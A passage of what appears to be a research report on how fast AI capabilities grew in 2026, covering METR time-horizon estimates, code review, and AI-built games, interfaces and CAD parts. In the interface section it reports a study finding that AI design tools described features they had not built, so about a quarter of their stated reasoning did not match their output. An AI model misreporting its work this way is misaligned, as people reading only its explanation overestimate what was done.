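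The company was trying to raise H in the formula by giving AI part of the human stage. This works only if AI finds the problems that people would have found. Quality did not drop suddenly. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to change later.

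Other evidence on quality is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests to popular open-source projects had no more signs of security weakness than people's. But compared with people's changes, the odds that a project would later reverse a change were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. People may have given agents simpler and better-defined jobs, which would make the agents' code look safer.

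Agarwal and colleagues looked at whole projects and found more cause for concern. After projects adopted agents, automatic checks produced about 18% more warnings, and a standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by about 39%. Some of the differences between these projects and the projects they were matched with had appeared before adoption, so agents may not have caused all of the increase. But complexity is the kind of problem O'Bryant worries about, and it could slow a project down long after a gain in speed has been measured.

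*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human code review entirely. Part of its evidence is the rapid rise in SWE-bench scores, which shows that agents have become much better at writing fixes that pass a project's tests. But a reviewer also has to judge whether a change is worth making and whether it will cause problems later, and passing tests doesn't show either. Progress on tasks that can be checked automatically may therefore relieve only part of the review bottleneck.

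The data in these studies all predate Fable 5. The records from the 718 firms end in March 2026, those from Microsoft and the company with the target end in April, and the marketplace data end in May. If the strongest current models can take over more of the review, the studies understate what AI now adds to finished software. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves.

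Besides writing and reviewing the code, somebody has to decide what to build, and other people have to find the result and want it. If the extra apps went unused because they were poor, better models could help by improving them. But if the reason was that people have limited time for new apps, faster writing and review would mostly produce more apps that nobody opens.

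## The length of task that AI can complete

How much finished software people get from AI depends on reviewers, managers and customers as well as on models. METR's time horizons measure only the models' capability. On this measure, progress has sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's finding that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original figure for 2019 to 2025. But most of the tasks involve software, and a program can check the answers. Models are also getting better at tasks that need human judgment, though it is much harder to say how fast.

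### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, averaging about five years' experience, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, experts estimate the length.

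Next, a model attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. METR assumes that each doubling in length reduces the model's odds of success by the same factor. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1.

Suppose that, on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, a model's odds of success are:

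odds = exp(4 − 0.8 log₂ *t*)

On a one-minute task, log₂ *t* is 0 and the odds of success are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Each doubling in length multiplies the odds by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the odds are even, so the exponent is zero, log₂ *t* is 5, and *t* is 32 minutes. At an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1, so the exponent is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Then log₂ *t* is about 3.27, and the 80% time horizon is about 10 minutes.

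Someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can therefore give it jobs only about a third as long as the headline figure. For nine successes out of ten, the limit is under five minutes. The gap was much wider in METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, where the 50% horizon was almost eleven times the 80% horizon.

A time horizon of two hours refers to the time a person would need for a task, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two developers could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of the same model after using it on jobs of the same length.

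### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval becomes this wide when a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, because few tasks are left to show where its limit is. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

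Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on such a task, since they might have to leave their jobs.

The November update includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

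A rise from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than one every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. But even at the slower pace, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, so capability has not stopped growing for this kind of work.

METR's testers generally come to a task with little background, and METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Beating them is therefore a lower standard than beating someone who knows the project well. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, would have finished many jobs on their own projects much sooner than a newcomer.

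### How a tenfold year can feel incremental

If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company releases a model every two months, each release lengthens the horizon by about 47% (2^(2/3.6) ≈ 1.47). Six releases in a year lengthen it about tenfold (1.47⁶ ≈ 10).

The curve from the earlier example shows what users would notice. The table assumes the curve's slope stays the same and only the time horizon grows.

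| | First model | After one release | After six releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 32 minutes | 47 minutes | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| Success on 10-minute jobs | 79% | 86% | 98% |
| Success on 32-minute jobs | 50% | 61% | 94% |
| Success on 4-hour jobs | 9% | 13% | 58% |

After one release, a user with 10-minute tasks would see the failure rate fall from about one in five to one in seven. If another user tried a few 4-hour tasks, the new model would probably fail nearly all of them, as the old one did. Both users could reasonably call the release incremental. A year later, the first would rarely see a failure, and the second could expect more than half of the 4-hour tasks to succeed.

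Progress between actual releases is less even than this. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That is a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.6 at the November pace. But Cotra doesn't take the exact figure literally, because the estimates for the longest tasks are so noisy.

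Even METR would struggle to detect the typical improvement from one release to the next. Its error bars have usually extended by about a factor of two in each direction, so two models' ranges stop overlapping only when one horizon is about four times as long as the other, which takes about seven months at the November pace. METR notes that direct comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. Still, if METR can't reliably tell consecutive releases apart with more than 200 tasks, a developer who tries a new model for a weekend has little chance of measuring the difference.

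### Why the trend is more certain than the horizons

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are often rough, though it treats them as exact. In the task set it introduced in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its experts' estimates were within a factor of four.

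*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the time horizons by between 28% and 47%, presumably because a task that some professionals fail is harder than it appears from the times of those who succeeded. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

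An error in METR's measurements of how long tasks take people changes the trend only if it affects long and short tasks differently. If METR's testers were all 2.3 times slower than they should have been, a horizon of 27 hours would really be about 12 hours and a horizon of one hour would really be 26 minutes, but the increase would still be 27-fold. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, however, their times would make long tasks look easier than they are and hide some of the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and has asked METR for the data.

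The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because older models scored lower on the new set and recent ones scored higher. In the March note, METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop could have meant that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thought the scores looked legitimate and that the drop showed how much a few tasks could affect the estimate.

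Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, would require a much larger improvement.

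This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1's was about 40 minutes in December 2024, so most of that rise was in the easy region. But the best models had already reached about an hour by March 2025, and since then they have been improving on tasks where a longer job really is harder for AI.

### Tasks that need judgment

For its update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

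Reports of the first test are hard to reconcile. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the same article quotes METR as placing newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design may be able to clear that bar without being good enough for METR to use, or the employees' judgment may cover different models. Either way, models have improved at designing evaluations but still don't do it dependably.

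In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, though they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. METR's results support the existence of a gap. Whether it is growing is harder to tell, because METR measures performance on verifiable tasks by how long the tasks take humans, and performance on open-ended tasks by its researchers' opinions. Nobody knows how many doublings in task length would take a model from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in the researchers' ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain difficult to establish.

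Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers another way to compare fields. In April it tested whether progress since 2023 was better described by a steady trend or by one that sped up. It fitted several curves to the earlier results, then checked which of them best predicted the later ones. It did this for four measures:

- Its own index, the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had accelerated.
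- METR's time horizons had accelerated.
- An index of mathematics tests had accelerated.
- An index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code, had not.

On the three measures that had accelerated, two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI points out that these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their efforts and where programs can check the answers. AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

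WeirdML complicates this explanation, because a program can check its answers too. It differs in that models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch thinks companies have not focused their recent training on these conditions. If so, checkable answers make fast progress possible, but companies also have to train for the kind of work in question. Gains in coding would then be less likely to spread to other fields without further effort. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

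### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

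The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This would mean Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in its analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

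METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. The size of the acceleration is therefore very uncertain. The evidence that progress sped up at all is stronger, since even METR's lowest estimate was slightly above the earlier pace, which makes a plateau in what the index measures unlikely.

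### How agents do on employees' own work

Employees at an AI company give agents messier jobs than those in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, reports how its agents did on such work. They did worse than on METR's original tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

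In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam compares the companies' 80% horizons with a projection that converts ECI scores into METR's time horizons. For September 2026, the projection gave 26.7 hours for the best models. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, implying horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Matching the projection to the models each company had tested reduced the ratios to 33 and 41.

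The 26.7 hours is a projected horizon for 80% success and is unrelated to METR's measured figure of 27 hours, which is for 50% success. Naam's ratios are therefore stronger evidence against the projection than against METR's measurements. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on real work, much shorter than 27 hours but far longer than 12 minutes.

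Some of the jobs may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. A few impossible jobs can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If one job in ten is impossible, whatever its length, a model must succeed at 89% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With the curve from the earlier example, this reduces the 80% horizon from about 10 minutes to about 5, but the 50% horizon only from 32 minutes to 26. METR avoids most of this problem by choosing tasks with clear instructions and criteria for success. Employees don't choose their tasks this way, and a user who gives an agent vague instructions loses time even if nobody could have followed them.

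Naam's second finding, which is more relevant to the question of a plateau, is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. A constant share of impossible jobs wouldn't explain that, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor each month. Employees may have handed over harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide some of the growth, or progress on messy work may really be slower. Four months of data from one company can't settle which explanation is right, but employees there could have found progress incremental while METR's horizons were doubling.

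### Longer tasks and new problem areas

METR's tasks are single pieces of work that are hard to divide. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A longer horizon therefore shows that models can keep a longer project coherent, which could make some new kinds of job practical.

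Suppose moving an old payroll program to a new language takes a skilled person 20 hours and can't be split into smaller tasks. With the slope from the earlier example, a model with a 5-hour horizon would succeed 17% of the time, and one with a 27-hour horizon 59% of the time. A company might well try the second model if it had good tests to catch failures, though it might never give the job to the first.

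Something like this has happened on METR's tests. Its March note lists six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete. One is to turn a small language model into a chatbot using reinforcement learning, which Opus 4.5 never managed and Opus 4.6 always did. On another, finding a formula that fits a set of data, success rose from 0% to 83%. On a third, neither model ever succeeded. By the test set out at the start, the chatbot task was new to AI, or at least to Anthropic's models. But it belongs to machine-learning engineering, where models could already do some tasks, so someone with a coarser list of problem areas would call the same result incremental.

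A time horizon is a poor guide to work outside the tests it comes from. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceived images poorly. If that ratio still held, a model with a 27-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of about 16 to 40 minutes on visual computer work. The ratio comes from earlier models, and the gap may have narrowed since. But many design programs require visual computer work, so a designer could see few of the gains that METR measures in code.

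## Design work: interfaces, 3D models, games and engineering parts

METR found that models were far worse at operating a computer by sight than at writing software. But an agent can often avoid the mouse and menus by writing a script that builds a 3D scene, adds buttons to a Figma file or sets the dimensions of a bracket, so progress in coding can carry over to design. Judging whether the result is good is often harder.

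### Games and 3D models

Simon Willison reports the most dramatic change. On 5 August 2026 he gave Claude Fable 5 his 2022 tweet of a GPT-3 game idea about a team of thieving raccoons and asked it to build the whole game. That day he wrote that it had done "a pretty good job". By November he was describing a game that looked right but "played really poorly". In *Moonlight & Mayhem* (2026), Willison reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made a much better game from the same prompt, though he later said it became dull after the first 90 seconds. In September he was still telling audiences that making a game fun was a job for people.

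A strategy game changed Willison's mind. In *Battle Drones* (2026), he says Fable 5 wrote the first version in July and it wasn't any fun. In October he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to "massively improve" the game. The model added units, buildings and better terrain, but he still got bored quickly. He then told it to make the game "a LOT more fun", and it spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing. He found the result deeply entertaining. By late October, coding agents had made 321 commits to the project. Willison had read almost none of the code, which was in TypeScript, a language he had hardly used.

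The new model may not account for all of the improvement, since the request and the hours of testing clearly mattered too. In July Willison had asked Fable 5 only for a minimal first version, and Opus 5.5 made a boring game before it made a good one. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026), Willison gives further examples, including a spot-the-difference game about trees that Opus 5.5 produced from a single prompt. He thought GPT-6 Astra's sense of fun was not quite as good, but he says he hasn't made an exhaustive study and isn't well versed in game design.

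Two other people each tried one game idea on successive models. *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes making a fighting game from a child's drawings. The June version, made mostly with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. Fable 5.2 then made a complete game in one attempt, and Toumbourou found it a lot of fun. In *Shepherd's Dog* (2026), van Gilst describes a game idea that several earlier models had failed to build in a single attempt. Fable 5 succeeded in 45 minutes, at a cost of more than €20, and van Gilst thought the game was really fun. That was in June, two months before the same model disappointed Willison, so when the large improvement came seems to depend on the game. All three already used AI to write code and chose to publish their successes, and Toumbourou had early access to Fable 5.2.

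*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test in which agents built games from 108 written descriptions. Each description was 2,500 to 5,100 words long and modelled on part of a popular commercial game. The agents started with an empty folder and had to find or make their own 3D objects. A typical build took several hours. Programs then tested whether the rules worked, and AI judges scored recordings of play. People also played pairs of games without knowing which model had made them and voted for the better one. The last column of the table gives each model's expected share of wins against an average opponent.

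| Model | Working rules (out of 100) | 3D presentation | Playability | Players' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 did equally well on the rules, but players strongly preferred Astra's games. Bai and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' logs and found that Kimi K3 did 64% of its debugging with checks that never displayed the game, while the two OpenAI models did about 90% of theirs by building the whole game or running it in a browser. This fits Willison's experience, in which the improvement came after a long session of playtesting. But the models also differed in other ways that could explain the votes, such as which company's harness they ran in, and four models are too few to separate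 the causes.

The test didn't include Opus 5.5, so it doesn't settle whether Willison is right about that model. Many of the tasks were also more ambitious than a game about trees. A high preference score doesn't mean that a game is fun, because players compared AI-made games only with one another.

In June, GPT-5.5 scored 39.5% across 140 games on an earlier benchmark, *GameCraft-Bench* (2026). It scored 54% on basic mechanics but only 39% on depth of content. The difference between 39.5% and 64.7% doesn't measure progress, because the two benchmarks set different tasks and scored them differently. The evidence that AI-made games improved during 2026 therefore comes mainly from people who tried the same idea repeatedly, and little evidence shows how mid-2025 models would have done.

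Evidence on 3D models by themselves is even thinner. Willison says the leading AI models got "really good" at making them in about four months, and can now make a credible model of almost anything in Blender, a 3D modelling program, or in code for a web browser. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, agents could also order objects from an AI service that generates 3D models. Only GPT-6 Astra got any of these objects into a playable game, and only rarely. Agents had difficulty checking an object's proportions and materials, finding the point around which it should turn, and making it move with the game, so an object that looked right in a picture could still need work before it was usable.

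### Interfaces

By 2025, AI tools could already turn a written prompt into a working web application, as Lau and Guo's review of coding assistants showed, so later models have been improving at a task AI could already do. *Generative UI* (2026) gives some direct evidence of that improvement. It describes a system that builds a custom web page in answer to any prompt, and found that pages from its newest models contained fewer errors than those from earlier models and that people preferred them. Human experts still made better pages overall, but the system at least matched them in half of the cases.

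Agents gained one new capability in March 2026, when Figma let them create and change designs directly in its own file format, which designers can then edit. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao et al., 2026) tested eleven models on this work. In each of the 84 tasks, the model received a product description, brand colours, basic components and images, and had to work out the layout of about nine screens on average. Professional designers then compared pairs of designs without knowing which model had made them. Opus 5.5 won 78% of its comparisons and GPT-6 Astra won 68%. Fable 5.1 won only 47%, although it cost more to run than Opus 5.5.

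Most of the designs had obvious faults. Across all eleven models, 70% of the designs had too much empty space, 68% had inconsistent data or logic, such as a progress bar that didn't match the number beside it, and 55% had overlapping elements. These figures include some weak models, so the best models presumably did better. The designers compared the models only with one another, so their comparisons don't show how far even Opus 5.5 is from a good human designer.

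The designs also differed in how easy they were to change later, which screenshots don't show. Opus 5.5 usually set up its screens so that elements would move to make room for longer text. The two GPT models mostly gave each element a fixed position, so a colleague who lengthened a heading might have to move everything below it by hand. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 for layout, but 16 points lower for the organisation of its files.

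Other studies suggest that AI interfaces are competent but not especially distinctive. *Usable but Conventional* (2026) asked people to rate prototypes made by AI and by human designers. The AI prototypes tended to follow familiar patterns, and people found them less stimulating. *Design Theater* (2026) gave 24 tasks to five tools that generate interfaces from prompts. The tools produced similar looks and layouts for the same task, though their colours varied more. They also described features they had not built. About 25% of the design reasoning they gave users was not reflected in the interface, and the figure was 34% for reasoning about what the interface was supposed to do. A manager who read only the explanation could easily overestimate how complete the prototype was.

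### A trial with designers and product managers

The best evidence on how much AI helps with interface design comes from *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by four Figma employees. They recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do but don't usually design it. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which changes a design in response to written prompts. Everyone had to change a social media app to a dark colour scheme, add an item to its settings menu and, in by far the hardest task, create a comment panel that opened with a click.

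| | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share finishing the comment panel | +2 points (unclear) | +38 points |
| Time saved on the dark version | 1 min 21 s lost (unclear) | 3 min 13 s (unclear) |
| Time saved on the settings menu | 1 min 10 s (unclear) | 4 min 34 s |
| Time saved on the comment panel | 7 min 41 s | 15 min |
| Time saved on all three tasks | 7 min 30 s (borderline) | 22 min 46 s |

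"Unclear" marks differences small enough to be due to chance. The designers' total time saving was barely statistically significant, and in a second analysis it was only about 3 minutes, which could easily be due to chance. Figma Make cut working time by about 20% on average across the tasks and both groups.

For product managers, the completion rate is the more important result. Across both conditions, 56% of them completed the comment panel. Figma Make raised completion by 38 points, which implies rates of about 37% without it and 75% with it. Stewart and colleagues timed only people who finished, so their comparison may understate how much time AI saved. The managers who finished without AI were probably the most skilled, while those who finished with it included people who would otherwise have failed.

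The trial is less informative about design as a whole. Participants had to match a picture of the finished screen, so they never had to decide what would look good or suit the users. Figma also sells the tool, but its employees reported weak results for designers, and an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

Surveys show that designers use AI often, but show less about what it lets them do. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 91% of designers used AI at least weekly, but people can use AI that often without having it do the design work. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) found that students at the Politecnico di Milano used it mainly for research, writing and brainstorming, and less for other stages of a project. To distinguish faster drafts from new kinds of work, researchers would have to ask designers which finished work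 they could not have made before, and how they know.

### Engineering parts

Computer-aided design (CAD) software stores a part as a solid, with an exact position for every face and edge. A language model can create such a part by writing a short program, often with a Python library called CadQuery. For a mounting plate, the program might draw a 100 by 60 mm rectangle, extend it to a thickness of 5 mm and cut an 8 mm hole for a bolt.

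*CADSmith* (2026) describes a system that checks and corrects such a program. The system runs the program for up to 60 seconds. If the program fails, an AI agent reads the error message and repairs the code, up to three times. Once the program runs successfully, geometry software measures the part's volume and overall dimensions and tests whether it is a valid solid. A second AI model then compares these measurements, and pictures of the part from three sides, with the original request.

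A valid solid can still be the wrong part. *CADBench* (2026) compares a part with the correct shape by measuring their overlap, which is the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. *BenchCAD* (2026) reports that specially trained systems have reached an overlap of about 92% on DeepCAD, a collection of relatively simple parts. But a part with high overlap can still be unusable. If the hole in the mounting plate were 10 mm out of place, the bolt would not go in, yet the overlap would still be more than 98%.

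Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-from-Code*, score parts in a way that catches this kind of mistake. An invalid solid scores zero. For a valid one, the formula is:

score = 0.4 × shape + 0.4 × interfaces + 0.2 × topology

Shape measures how well the volumes and surfaces match. Topology counts separate pieces, holes through the part and enclosed spaces. For interfaces, the program checks regions that must be solid or must be empty, such as the path of a bolt. The part with the misplaced hole would score about 0.98 for shape and 1 for topology. If that hole were its only interface, the part would score 0 for interfaces, because solid metal fills the bolt's path. Its total would be about 0.59.

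Li and colleagues gave six recent models up to three hours for each task. On 44 tasks that required building a part from engineering drawings, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 0.891 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.742. Opus 5.5, which the designers had preferred for interfaces, came fifth with 0.597. The models have different strengths in design, so a single trend for "AI design" would hide these differences.

Assemblies were harder. The 13 tasks included gear systems and factory frames, with an average of 262 components. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest at 0.688, while Gemini 4 Argon fell to 0.295, partly because it sometimes kept analysing details and never delivered the required files. The score counts correct parts, positions and connections separately, so 0.688 doesn't mean 69% of the assemblies would work.

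*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) gives a better idea of what models could do earlier. Five of the eight models tested dated from 2025, and each had one attempt at a task, with no chance to correct mistakes. Of 2,400 programs for new parts, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but only 432, or 18% of the total, also met every engineering requirement that applied. Changing an existing part was much easier. Depending on the model, 59% to 72% of edits made the requested change without damaging anything else.

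Some mistakes appear only when an engineer changes a dimension. In one part, changing the radius of a flange, or projecting rim, also moved the ring of bolt holes and altered the base of a cone. The part was valid at every size, but at the smallest size the simulated stress in the metal was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the correct design. Even the best AI model produced parts that matched the correct design's behaviour under load in only 46% of the comparisons that Singh and colleagues could make.

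They also gave the models pairs of parts to join. A model had to choose the faces or edges that meet, name the type of joint, locate it and predict how the parts would move. The best model chose the right faces or edges first in 62.5% of cases, but got everything right in only 15.8%. *MUSE* (2026) found that two parts can have the right type of joint and still fit poorly. For example, a rotating joint is the right type for a 10 mm shaft and a 9.9 mm hole, but the shaft won't go in.

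The tests are weak evidence of whether a part can be manufactured. Singh and colleagues checked that walls were at least 1 mm thick, that holes were at least 2 mm wide and that no hole was more than eight times as deep as it was wide. They call these general screens, which don't certify that a factory could make the part. The two benchmarks also can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, because Singh and colleagues allowed one attempt and counted a part only if it met every requirement, whereas Li and colleagues allowed hours of work and gave partial credit. Newer models are probably better at CAD, but much of the difference in scores must come from differences between the tests.

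### Automatic checks and human taste

Geometry has an advantage over other kinds of design because a program can check it. Li and colleagues automatically generate CAD tasks with known answers, so a company could train a model on many of them without paying anyone to mark the results. An agent can also measure the part it has made and try again. Programs can check interfaces only partly. They can detect text that runs off the screen, but *UXBench* (2026) lists faults that appear only when a person or agent uses the interface, such as a button that doesn't respond or an error screen with no way back.

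Games have the same problem. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a developer describes leaving Fable 5 to add scenery and features to a game overnight, and still having to look for sideways cars at seven in the morning. The developer thought the unsolved problem was getting the game to automatically check for mistakes, for example by confirming that the boat is in the water.

The results only partly fit this explanation. Assemblies remain one of the weakest areas even though a program can check every joint, and Willison saw a jump in fun, which nobody can write a test for. A check may not help much if companies haven't trained models on that kind of task, as may have happened with WeirdML, or if agents use the check badly. Li and colleagues found that agents' own checks sometimes reinforced a mistaken idea of the part. Agents may also be able to make games more fun indirectly. By playing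 a strategy game hundreds of times, an agent can discover that one unit always wins or that nothing happens for the first five minutes. Fixing such faults could make the game much more enjoyable, even if the agent has no sense of fun.

Some of what designers call taste can be automated in a similar way. Huang and colleagues asked AI judges to score the interfaces. The judges agreed with professional designers in 66% of comparisons when they gave one overall score, and in 77% when they used 22 detailed criteria. The researchers also trained a small model on 1,485 examples of a stronger model repairing faulty designs. Designers preferred the trained model's work to the original version's in 90 of 100 comparisons. But the small model started from a low level, and it learned to repair known faults. Such training could remove overlapping text without making a design any less conventional, so AI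 interfaces may next improve more in reliability than in originality.

### Faster design and new designers

For professional interface designers, the evidence mostly supports the view that AI does old work faster. The tools already made working prototypes in 2025, and in the Figma trial designers clearly saved time only on the hardest task. The gains may be larger or smaller on real projects, where designers have to decide what to make.

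Besides saving product managers time, the same tool roughly doubled the number who could finish the comment panel. By this report's definitions, that work was new to some of them, though routine for designers. This is the strongest evidence in this area that AI lets people do design work they couldn't do before, but it covers one small task and people who already opened Figma at least once a month.

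The games are a stronger case of something new to AI, since van Gilst and Toumbourou had tried earlier models on the same ideas and got worse results. It is less clear that the games were new to the users, because all three were comfortable with software and could perhaps have built them with enough time. But in January Toumbourou thought a whole game was an unreasonable amount of work for a birthday present, and by November one request to a model was enough. "The same thing faster" is a poor description of such a large reduction in work for someone who would otherwise not have started.

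There is no good evidence yet on how many people play games made with AI or use parts it designed, and a birthday game may have only a few players. The extra apps that Demirer and colleagues counted did not raise total use, which is a reason for caution. The games also aren't necessarily original. Battle Drones imitates Command & Conquer, which came out in 1995, and Willison says the challenge now is to think of delightful games that wouldn't exist without AI.

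## Kinds of work that earlier models could not do

Few people recorded how well the AI models of 2025 made games or 3D models, so it is hard to prove that this work is new to AI. Software security has better records because researchers have given older and newer models the same tasks. In cryptography, a model found a serious weakness that expert reviewers had missed. In one study, researchers examined whether coding agents let programmers do work that is new to them, even if it is routine for others.

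### Breaking into software

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is code that misuses it, for example to take over the computer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest one it found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

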